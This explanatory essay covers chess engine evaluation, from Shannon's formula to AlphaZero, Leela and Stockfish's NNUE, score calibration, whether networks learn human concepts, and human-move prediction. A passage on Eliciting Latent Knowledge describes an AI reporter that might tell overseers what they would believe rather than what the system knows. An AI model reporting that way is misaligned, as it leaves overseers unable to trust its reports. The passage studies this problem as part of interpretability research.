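# Do learned chess evaluations match human ideas of a good position, and can people understand and check them?

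## How chess engines score positions, and what players mean by a good one

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. Nearly all engines look ahead through continuations and give each position where they stop a number estimating how good it is for one side. Programmers call the rule that produces this number an evaluation function. For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote these rules using ideas players already had, such as counting pieces or noticing an exposed king. The leading engines now compute the number with a neural network whose weights (its adjustable internal numbers) come from training.

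These engines play far better than any person. It is much less clear whether their scores match what players mean by a good position, or whether their networks contain ideas a player would recognize. This matters to anyone who wants to learn from an engine or check its work, because a person checking a stronger player has to use human concepts.

### The true value of a position

Chess has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position has a definite result if both sides play perfectly. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) distinguished three cases, which an exact evaluation function would score as +1 (White can force a win), −1 (Black can force a win) or 0 (each side can force at least a draw). A machine with this function could play perfectly by checking every legal move and choosing the one with the best value for its side.

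Some games have such a function. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a short calculation on the pile sizes tells who wins. Nobody knows such a shortcut for chess, and checking every possible game would take far too long. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per turn, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and about 10<sup>120</sup> ways to play out a 40-move game. A machine that checked one of these every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Programmers have worked out exact results only for positions with very few pieces, which they store in databases called tablebases. In other positions, an engine has to stop searching at some point and estimate.

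### Shannon's formula

Shannon noticed that most maxims in chess teaching are claims about how to evaluate a position. For example, a queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Rooks belong on open files (columns without pawns), certain pawns are weak, and an exposed king is a liability until the endgame. He built an example evaluation function from maxims like these. For each feature in the table below, the function subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by a fixed weight. The score is the sum of the results.

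| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) | −0.5 |
| Mobility | 0.1 |

Doubled pawns share a file, a backward pawn has fallen behind neighbouring pawns and cannot safely advance, and an isolated pawn has no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file. Mobility is the number of legal moves. The king counts for 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Shannon allowed for many more terms.

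Suppose that the two sides have the same pieces but White has seven pawns to Black's six. One of White's pawns is isolated and another is backward, while Black's are all sound. White has 28 legal moves and Black has 34. The formula gives:

1 − 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × (28 − 34) = 1 − 1 − 0.6 = −0.6

The extra pawn is worth +1, the two pawn weaknesses cancel it, and Black's greater mobility leaves Black better by six tenths of a pawn. Engines usually report such scores in centipawns, originally hundredths of a pawn, so this one would appear as −60.

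Anyone can see how this number was calculated, and a player who disagrees with it can point to the term that seems wrong. Shannon described the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough estimates, and he thought that counterexamples could probably be found to any chess principle.

He also pointed out that an exact function, which returns only +1, 0 or −1, would not show how hard a position is to win. To a perfect player, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. In practical play, being a queen ahead is an easy win, but being a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one. An approximate score with many possible values can reflect that difference.

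### Looking ahead

A formula of this kind is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula counts White as a queen ahead, but that lead lasts only one move. Shannon proposed following the forcing moves until the position is quiet and applying the formula there, which is also roughly how people calculate.

Engines combine the scores by minimax search. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The lowest scores in the three groups are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees +1. A deeper search alternates between highest and lowest in the same way, and the sequence of best moves it finds is called the principal variation. The score an engine displays therefore usually belongs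 to the position at the end of that variation, several moves ahead, and only indirectly to the one on the board.

Engines cannot follow every line very far. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips lines that provably cannot change the result, but other shortcuts are riskier. The developers of Stockfish, a free, open-source engine, estimate in their FAQ that at high search depths version 15.1 considers only about 1.5 of the 20 to 40 legal moves per turn. They say it misses some short checkmates as a result.

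### AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

Engines surpassed the best human players using handcrafted evaluation. By 2016 Stockfish scored positions on piece values, mobility, trapped pieces, pawn structure, king safety and many smaller patterns, with different piece values for the middlegame and the endgame. The score was still a weighted sum like Shannon's, although automatic tuning had helped set the weights.

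*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind that replaced all of this with a neural network. The network receives the current position, the positions just before it, and facts that the rules require, such as whether castling is still legal. The developers did not program in any piece values, such as a queen being worth more than a knight. The network's policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and its value head gives the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero learned by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours, with training pushing the value head's output towards the actual results.

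AlphaZero also searches differently. Its method, Monte Carlo tree search, builds up a tree of continuations one line at a time:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves down the tree. It favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head, a high average score so far, and few earlier visits.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network scores it.
3. The program adds that score to the running average of every move on the path.
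4. After many repetitions (800 per move in training), it plays the move with the most visits, or during training picks one at random in proportion to the visits.

This averaging differs substantially from minimax. Silver and colleagues argued that a neural network occasionally makes large errors, and that minimax tends to carry the largest ones up to the final score, while averaging lets errors cancel out. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, but in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8 it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

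The Elo scale measures chess strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. With draws counting as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64%, which corresponds to a difference of about 100 points. A difference of 400 points predicts a score of about 91%. Differences are meaningful only within one pool of opponents. Stockfish's developers consider it almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, because a person would first have to score at least a handful of draws and wins against it.

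DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers built an open-source successor along the same lines, Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0). *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes one of its recent networks, BT5. It has 240 million weights in 15 layers, and each layer holds 1,024 numbers for each of the 64 squares. BT5 outputs move probabilities and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and it plays at close to superhuman level without search. Researchers often study Leela to learn what chess networks compute, because they can download networks like BT5 and examine their internal workings.

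### How Stockfish dropped its handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish kept its fast minimax-style search but now uses a small neural network to score the position at the end of each line. This type of network, called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), was first developed by programmers of shogi (Japanese chess). A typical chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the previous calculation rather than recalculate everything. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor, taking under a microsecond per position.

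Stockfish's developers added NNUE to its code on August 6, 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 93 Elo points over the handcrafted evaluation in 60,000 fast games, and about 89 points in 40,000 slower games. According to the wiki article *Stockfish NNUE*, the engine's search ran at about half its former speed, so the gain from judging each position better outweighed the loss from examining fewer positions.

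Stockfish 12 followed on September 2, 2020. It used NNUE by default, but the handcrafted evaluation was still available as an alternative, according to Stockfish's release note. The developers deleted the old code in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to a passage from the project's wiki that a Lichess user reproduced in *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. With a gap of that size, the weaker side is expected to score about 19% of the points. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, was the first official version without a handcrafted evaluation.

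The early NNUE networks learned to predict the scores that an engine reached after a moderately deep search. The training data now rely on Leela. For version 19, released on September 5, 2026, the Stockfish team used hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored, so Stockfish's evaluation comes partly from a network in the AlphaZero tradition. People still decide which facts about the board go into the network (version 19 added inputs that describe pairs of pawns), but they no longer decide how much each fact is worth.

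Stockfish 19 is probably the strongest engine of late 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which was already at or near the top of the rating lists. A development version of Stockfish won the January to April 2026 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, beating a newer engine, Reckless, 59 to 41 in the final (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela had lost the final in each of the previous six seasons.

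The top engines have similar ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates engines in two chess variants that shuffle the starting pieces. Reckless led Stockfish 18 by eight points in the first and trailed it by seven in the second, with Torch and PlentyChess close behind. Leela, which needs a graphics processor to run well, was also near the top of the first list.

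### What a score of +1.00 means now

When engines scored positions with a weighted sum of pieces and other features, +1.00 meant an advantage worth about a pawn. Network scores are much more loosely tied to material, so Stockfish's developers redefined the unit. Since version 15.1, released in December 2022, a score of +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. A score of 0.00 means a draw is nearly certain. The developers fitted this scale to games Stockfish played against itself.

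Other conversions give different figures. In a Lichess forum thread, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, a user compared Stockfish's curve with the formula the site uses to turn centipawns into winning chances. At +1.00, Stockfish's curve implies that the better side wins half the games and draws nearly all the others, or about 0.75 points per game. The Lichess formula gives 59% for the same score. It gives 50% for a level position, so it must count draws as half a win. A Stockfish score is now a forecast about games between two copies of Stockfish, although it still looks like a number of pawns.

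### What players mean by a good position

Players judge positions by a few standard textbook ideas. Material is the total value of a player's pieces. King safety is how hard it is for the opponent to build an attack on the king. Activity is how much the pieces can do from where they stand, which Shannon's mobility term measures crudely. Pawn structure covers weak pawns and strong ones, such as a passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop from becoming a queen.

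No single feature decides whether a position is good. Contributors to the Chessprogramming wiki describe how a player may give up material for a better structure or a mating attack, and may disregard pawns when the pieces are active enough. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) took 100,000 positions that the engine scored as clearly better for the player to move and 100,000 that it scored as clearly worse. That player was ahead in material in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. Material, the easiest feature to count, is therefore a strong signal, but in the other 38.5% of the better positions the advantage had to come from something else.

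Players also want a plan they can carry out. If Black has a backward pawn that cannot move, White can attack it with rooks, tie Black's pieces to its defence, and then start a second attack on the other side of the board. A player who sees this plan will call the position good partly because of it, and will feel less comfortable in an equally favourable position where the next step is unclear. Shannon's formula has no term for this, since a plan depends on what the player understands as well as on where the pieces are.

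When computer chess was just beginning, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater argued in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* (1950) that people and machines would need concepts with "a certain equivalence" to play the same game, even though a master's concepts were too subtle to program except in their simplest form. Handcrafted engines had equivalent concepts because programmers put them in. AlphaZero reached a higher level without being given these concepts. Its network may have learned equivalent ones, or it may have found another effective way to evaluate positions.

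### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three different ways in which an engine's evaluation might fail to match a person's.

An engine and a person can differ in their **verdicts**, meaning who stands better or by how much. This is the easiest difference to measure, but it doesn't show why they disagree. In the worked example above, Shannon's formula put Black ahead by 0.6. A player who used the same concepts but set the penalty for a weak pawn at 0.1 instead of 0.5 would get 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = +0.2 and put White ahead.

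**Concepts.** An engine and a person may or may not evaluate a position by the same properties. Agreement on the verdict is weak evidence that they do, since two quite different calculations can give the same number. Anyone could see which properties a handcrafted evaluation used by reading its formula. With a network, researchers have to study its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for a given position.

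Researchers have two main tools for testing whether a network represents and uses human concepts. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a concept, such as whether the king is safe, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds on positions it has not seen before, the activations contain information about the concept, though the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change the activations to see how the network's output changes. If altering the part that seems to represent king safety shifts the score or the choice of move in the expected way, that is evidence that the network uses that information.

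**Playability.** A position can be a poor choice for a person even when the player and the engine agree completely that White is winning, and for the same reasons. The win might depend on finding eight difficult moves in a row, each the only one that works. Stockfish would find them, and it scores the position as if they will be played. A club player would probably go wrong by the third, and might do better with a smaller advantage and a simpler plan.

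## Why training on results need not produce human concepts

Training rewards AlphaZero's network for predicting results and moves, so a concept such as king safety will develop only if it helps with those predictions. Only experiments can settle whether it does, but the training formula leaves a lot of room for the network to develop concepts that people don't use.

### AlphaZero's loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. Silver and colleagues give AlphaZero's loss as:

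*l* = (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π<sub>a</sub> log *p*<sub>a</sub> + *c* Σ θ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>

The term (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> trains the value head, whose estimate is *v*. Each training position comes from a self-play game, and *z* is the result of that game for the player to move (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). If *v* is 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the error is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64.

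The middle term trains the policy head. For each legal move *a*, π<sub>a</sub> is the share of the search's visits that went to that move, and *p*<sub>a</sub> is the probability the policy head gave it. The term is smallest when the two match, so the policy head learns to predict, without searching, how the search would distribute its visits after 800 repetitions. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ<sub>i</sub>, multiplied by a constant *c*. It discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its training positions.

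The squared error determines what the value head learns to estimate. Suppose that 100 training games pass through positions the network cannot tell apart, and that the player to move wins 30, draws 60 and loses 10. If the value head answers *v* each time, its average squared error is:

0.3(1 − *v*)<sup>2</sup> + 0.6*v*<sup>2</sup> + 0.1(−1 − *v*)<sup>2</sup> = *v*<sup>2</sup> − 0.4*v* + 0.4

The average squared error is smallest at *v* = 0.2, the average of the 100 results. The average minimizes this error for any mixture of results, because the error equals the variance of the results, which does not depend on *v*, plus the squared distance between *v* and their average. If the developers had used the distance between *z* and *v* instead of its square, the best answer here would have been 0, the median result. Because they used the square, the value head estimates the expected result. On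 the usual scale, where a draw is half a point, 0.2 corresponds to 0.6 points per game.

The average is over AlphaZero's own games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how a new training run generated such games. Both sides picked moves partly at random for the first 30 plies (15 moves each), and the program added noise to the policy head's probabilities throughout. In 80% of games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. The value head therefore estimates how a game would end between two recent copies of AlphaZero playing under these conditions. A position that is easy for AlphaZero to win gets a high value even if a person would find it very hard to win.

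The average also hides a difference that players care about. A dead draw and a wild position that each side wins half the time both have an expected result of 0. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that early Leela networks followed AlphaZero in counting a draw as half a win. Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted wins, draws and losses separately, so a user can tell the two positions apart.

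Training on results does not rule out human concepts. Several older programs learned from results using features that people had chosen, whereas AlphaZero's network had to form its own. Silver and colleagues mention NeuroChess, whose network learned to predict the outcome of the game from 175 handcrafted features, and Meep, which learned the weights of handcrafted features through self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games.

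The network needs some way of grouping positions. After the opening, most positions occur only once, so the network cannot average over many games from the same position and has to rely on others that it treats as similar. It might group together positions with an exposed king, if games from them tend to end the same way. But two groupings that predict results equally well get the same loss, even if a player would recognize only one of them.

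### Good play does not fix the evaluation

An engine that uses minimax can play superbly without scoring positions correctly, because minimax only compares scores to see which is larger. If a programmer replaces every score with its cube, the order of the scores stays the same, so the engine chooses the same move. The same is true of any other change that preserves the order. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe this as "insensitivity to monotonic transformations", and explain that a method based on averages also needs the sizes of the scores to be meaningful.

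Suppose an engine is choosing between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. Both replies to A lead to positions that score 0.6, while the replies to B lead to scores of 1.0 and 0.1.

| Scores | Move | Positions after the replies | Minimax | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Original | B | 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Cubed | A | 0.216 and 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.22 |
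| Cubed | B | 1.0 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 |

With the original scores, both methods choose A. With the cubed scores, minimax still chooses A, but averaging chooses B by 0.50 to 0.22. Cubing reduces 0.6 to about 0.22 and leaves 1.0 unchanged, so one excellent outcome raises the average more than two good ones do.

Real engines do not fit this example exactly. AlphaZero's search visits the opponent's better reply more often as it goes on, so it does not give both replies equal weight. With the cubed scores, B stays ahead only while more than about 22% of the visits after B go to the position worth 1.0, so a long enough search might switch back to A. Stockfish adds shortcuts to minimax, and some of them depend on the size of the scores. These skip a move when no plausible change in the evaluation could make it worth playing, and a programmer who cubed the scores would have to adjust their thresholds.

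The way an engine plays does not fully determine even the order of its scores. An engine could add half a pawn in White's favour to its score for every position in which both sides have lost the right to castle. That right never comes back, so once both sides have lost it, every position in the search gets the same bonus and their order stays the same, except where the game has ended and the rules fix the score. The engine would then play essentially the same moves while rating White half a pawn too high. Perfect play determines even less of the order. An engine that scores all won positions above all drawn ones, and all drawn ones above all lost ones, never gives up a win or a draw, however it ranks the won positions among themselves.

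Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, conclude that chess scores form an ordinal scale. Only the order of scores has meaning, so a position at +0.80 isn't necessarily "twice as good" as one at +0.40. Ban, in *Automatic Learning of Evaluation, with Applications to Computer Chess*, instead develops a theory of what an evaluation means and has a program fit its evaluation to the results of games by masters or other programs. Course notes from the University at Buffalo, *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), object that engines can rescale their scores in any way that keeps the moves in order, so a score need not have a fixed relation to results.

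The objection is right about engines in general but weaker for AlphaZero, because its value head is trained to predict game results and its search averages those predictions. In Stockfish, a separate calibration links scores to results, and the developers can change it without affecting how the engine plays.

They did so on September 1, 2026, four days before releasing version 19. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the programmer's note. Using about two million recent games between versions of Stockfish, the developers reduced from 385 to 304 the constant that converts internal scores into displayed ones. An advantage that used to appear as +1.00 now appears as about +1.27. The change affects only the scores and the chances of a win, draw or loss that Stockfish displays.

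### What +1.00 means for engines and for people

The 50% chance of winning that Stockfish still attaches to +1.00 applies to games in which each copy of the engine has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The calibration of September 2026 also gives the chances at other scores. When the pieces and pawns on the board add up to 58 points, out of 78 at the start of the game, the chance of winning from a displayed score *x* is approximately:

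1 / (1 + exp((1 − *x*) / 0.199))

The same formula with −*x* in place of *x* gives the chance of losing, as a contributor explains in the TalkChess forum thread *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations*. The remaining games are draws. At +1.00, the better side loses about one game in 20,000, and its expected score is 75%.

The Lichess formula, which is based on games between people, converts *cp* centipawns into:

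1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × *cp*))

Lichess calls the result a chance of winning, and *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) calls it a win probability. Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* more accurately calls it an expected score. Lichess's 59% at +1.00 should therefore be compared with Stockfish's expected score of 75%, not with its win probability of 50%. Comparing it with the 50% would wrongly suggest that people convert a +1.00 advantage more reliably than Stockfish does.

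Both human and engine figures depend on who is playing. The Lichess curve comes from games in which both players were rated at least 2300 on the site. According to *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), its developer fitted it to 75,000 data points from June 2022. For grandmasters, the blogger jk_182 analysed about 4,500 recent games and kept those where a player was rated over 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points. The curve in the resulting post, *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, has the same form but is about twice as steep, with a coefficient of 0.007545 instead of 0.00368.

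The table applies these formulas to four scores.

| Displayed score | Stockfish against itself: chance of winning | Stockfish against itself: expected score | Grandmasters: expected score | Lichess players rated 2300 or more: expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 8% | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92% | 96% | 76% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99% | nearly 100% | 82% | 68% |

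The comparison is rough because the curves come from different versions of Stockfish. The Lichess data predate version 15.1, which changed the unit and made displayed scores somewhat smaller, so the figures in the last column might be a few points too low.

The curves have very different shapes. Between two copies of Stockfish, an advantage of +0.50 usually leads to a draw and an advantage of +1.50 usually wins. Human results change more gradually as the advantage grows. Grandmasters appear to score more from +0.50 than Stockfish does against itself, presumably because a human opponent is more likely to make a mistake in a slightly worse position. They score much less from +1.50. To expect 75% of the points, Stockfish needs +1.00, a grandmaster needs nearly +1.50 and a player on the Lichess curve needs about +3.00.

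People don't always win, even with an enormous advantage. The University at Buffalo notes include a curve relating engine scores to human results, based on more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated about 2000. The curve levels off about 2.5 percentage points short of 0% and 100%, so players in hopeless positions still scored occasionally. According to the notes, the steepness of such a curve depends on the players' rating, so no single formula converts engine scores to human results.

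Some Stockfish scores show how far away a known win is, rather than forecasting the result. When Stockfish 16 or later finds a forced path to a position that a tablebase lists as won, it displays 200.00 minus 0.01 for each ply in the path. A score of 199.50 therefore means that the path is 25 moves long.

A player can therefore disagree with an engine's number without disagreeing about the position. If a 2300-rated player calls a +1.00 position "slightly better", that fairly describes the results players of that strength get from it. Comparing how people and engines rank positions avoids some of this confusion, as does converting their evaluations to expected scores for the same group of players.

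### The case for familiar concepts

Even if a network's scores matched human results perfectly, its concepts might still be different.

For example, in the usual version of Nim, the player who takes the last match wins. A player can find out who is winning by writing the size of each pile in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move loses. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player to move loses. Most beginners don't know this rule, but many discover that when only two equal piles are left, the second player can win by copying every move in the other pile. This simpler idea is correct but covers few positions. A network trained on the results of Nim games might learn the binary rule, or it might learn the copying idea along with many special cases. If both methods give the right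 answers for a set of positions, nobody could tell from the network's outputs on those positions which one it had learned.

The main reason to expect human concepts in chess networks is that a game may have only a few really useful features. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims. The first is that in most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly all the information that matters far away. For example, someone across a room can learn nearly everything relevant about the air in a tyre from its pressure and temperature, without tracking any molecules. The second is that such summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and the third is that many different kinds of learning system will arrive at approximately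 the same ones.

In chess, the equivalent of distance is the number of moves ahead. A pawn structure may last for thirty moves, while the exact square of a queen may stop mattering after two. Tracking pawn structure should therefore help any system that predicts the result of a game. So should tracking material, which was such a strong signal in Press and Golubev's sample that a good predictor could hardly do without it.

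If the hypothesis holds for chess, networks with different designs and training data should develop similar features, and many of these should correspond to concepts players already have. The match should be best for lasting properties such as material and pawn structure. It should not get much worse as networks become stronger, because stronger networks would learn the same features more accurately.

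A short summary is enough for the air in a tyre because molecules collide constantly, which destroys the details of where each one started, but chess has no such process. A pawn one square further back can decide an endgame forty moves later. The argument therefore seems strongest for quiet positions with a stable structure, and weakest for tactical ones, where the result may depend on a single square.

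Nim also shows that strong learners could agree with each other without agreeing with people. Every sufficiently good Nim player might arrive at the binary rule, yet a beginner would still not recognize it. Human chess concepts developed under human limits. People can calculate only a few lines, so they need concepts that make calculation unnecessary. A large network like BT5 has less need for such shortcuts.

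McGrath and colleagues explain why AlphaZero is an unusually good test. Researchers had already found recognizable concepts in other neural networks, but those networks had learned from data made by people, and in some cases from categories chosen by people. Those networks also performed no better than people. AlphaZero learned from its own games and, with search, plays better than any person. McGrath and colleagues found that its activations contain information about many human chess concepts, but this alone does not show that the network uses that information.

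### The case for unfamiliar concepts

Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's Views on AGI Safety* (2019) reports that Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has suggested that human concepts may be most common in networks of intermediate ability. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent useful concepts properly and rely on muddled versions of them. As networks approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that point, they may develop concepts that work better than ours but that people do not recognize.

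For chess, this predicts that the match with human concepts will improve as networks get stronger, then decline at some level above the best human players. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts no such decline. Researchers could in principle test these predictions by comparing networks of different strengths, or the same network at different stages of training.

It is less obvious how to measure a network's strength when testing Olah's suggestion. AlphaZero is superhuman when it searches, but any concepts it has are in the network, which plays less well alone. If the network alone plays about as well as a strong human, Olah's suggestion would lead us to expect human concepts in it, so finding them would not count against it. A network such as BT5, which is close to superhuman without search, is a better test, and one far beyond human strength without search would be better still.

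Unfamiliar concepts would also make explanations less reliable. A program could still describe its moves in terms of king safety and pawn structure, but that description might have little to do with how it chose them. McGrath and colleagues warn that if a network has no meaningful internal representations, explanations of what it does may amount to "some alternative rationalisation".

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal after the diamond is stolen. The system may have information that reveals the theft, but a person watching the screen doesn't. The developers therefore train an additional component,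 a "reporter", to use the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Two very different reporters could do equally well in training. One translates what the system has worked out into an answer, while the other predicts what a person would believe after looking at the screen. Both give the same answer whenever the people who provide the training answers are right. They differ when those people are wrong, which is when an honest answer would be most useful.

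Translation may itself be difficult, because the system may represent the vault without any separate part corresponding to "the diamond", just as a description of every atom in the room would not contain the word. Christiano, Cotra and Xu allow for this mismatch because they are looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. They do not argue that it is likely.

In chess, suppose researchers train a reporter on a network's activations to answer the question "Is White's king safe?", using answers from grandmasters. The reporter might learn to read the network's own assessment of the danger, or it might learn to predict a grandmaster's answer from information about open files and missing pawns, which the activations also contain. On ordinary positions, the two methods would give nearly identical answers. But if the king looks exposed, no attack works, and the network's assessment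 reflects this, the first method would give the answer "safe" and the second "unsafe".

High accuracy on expert-labelled positions therefore cannot show which kind of reporter the researchers have trained. They would need to test it on positions where experts are wrong and the right answer can be found another way. This is easier in chess than in most fields, because a strong engine can often check whether an attack works by playing it out, and tablebases give the correct result for simple endgames.

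## Comparing the choices of engines and people

The easiest way to compare an engine with a person is to look at the moves they choose and the positions they prefer. This doesn't require access to the engine's neural network, and websites hold records of billions of human games.

### How often engines pick the human move

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) gave engines positions from Lichess games and counted how often each engine chose the move the person had played. They made nine test sets, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with 10,000 games in each. They left out moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock and the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

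"Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior" tested Stockfish at each search depth from 1 to 15 and eight versions of Leela from different stages of its training. It also introduced nine networks, called Maia. Their design is based on AlphaZero's, but each network learned from 12 million human games in one rating band, and its policy head learned to predict the move a person would play. Maia chooses its move without search.

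| Program | Highest match rate | Rating band where it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on the 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on the 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on the 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

Weakening an engine did not make it play like a weaker person. Every version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones, even the version that searched only one ply ahead. One mid-strength version of Leela matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Only the Maia networks matched the most moves when the players were near the level the networks were trained on.

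The version of Stockfish in this experiment still used a handcrafted evaluation, yet it matched human moves less often than Leela did. This shows that an engine can use human concepts and still choose moves that people usually don't. It doesn't prove that learned evaluations are closer to human ones, because the two engines also search differently.

No program could get close to 100%, because people are inconsistent. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, point out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Leela's 46% should therefore be compared with Maia's 53%, which makes it fairly high for a program not trained to imitate people.

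Some human moves are easy to predict, since almost anyone would recapture a queen. All the programs predicted moves better when one move was much stronger than the rest. But Maia's lead over Leela was about the same in those positions as in less obvious ones, and Maia was also better at predicting large mistakes.

### Newer models of human play

Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Tang and colleagues compared it with the engines on medium-length online games:

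| Players' rating | Stockfish, depth 15 | Leela, strongest version tested | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 47.8% | 53.9% |

Stockfish matches players' moves less often than Maia-2 does, by 15 percentage points for the weakest group but only 9 for the strongest. As people improve, their choices become more like Stockfish's. At least part of the difference between people and engines is therefore human error rather than a lasting difference in taste.

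In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games. Allie takes the whole sequence of moves that led to a position as input, and predicts what a person will play, how long they will think and when they will resign. It matched 55.7% of human moves in a new test set of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia networks.

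In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same test set. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate current predictor of human moves. Personal style probably explains some of its misses, since adapting the original Maia to one person's games added 4 to 5 percentage points when there were at least 5,000 games to learn from.

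Maia-3 also predicts human moves substantially better when it can see the seven previous positions as well as the current one. How a position arose affects the best move only through a few rules, such as those on castling and repetition, but it also affects which move a person chooses, presumably because people follow plans and look for moves that continue them.

Monroe and colleagues trained the same network design on Leela's self-play games instead of human ones. With it, Leela was more than 100 Elo points stronger than with an older type of network of about the same size. Networks of this kind seem to play like people or like engines depending mostly on the games they learn from.

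### Catching cheats

Human and engine moves differ enough to help identify players who secretly use an engine. Kenneth Regan, an International Master and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, began working on detecting such cheating after an accusation at the 2006 world championship match. He has used his statistical model to judge allegations for FIDE, the international chess federation, according to his blog post *London Calling* (2018).

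The model estimates how likely an honest player of a given rating is to choose each legal move. An engine first scores all the moves. For each move *i*, the model takes the difference δ<sub>i</sub> between its score and that of the best move, and scales the difference down when one side is far ahead. It then finds probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy:

log *p*<sub>i</sub> = log *p*<sub>1</sub> × exp((δ<sub>i</sub> / *s*)<sup>*c*</sup>)

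Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of the best move, and *s* and *c* describe the player. Regan's post *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) explains that *s* mainly reflects how sensitive the player is to small differences between moves, while *c* controls how often the player makes large mistakes. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth fitted these parameters to tournament games by players of different strengths. The current version of the model, described in Regan's *Chess Research and Public Interests* (2026), adds a third parameter and uses engine scores from several search depths.

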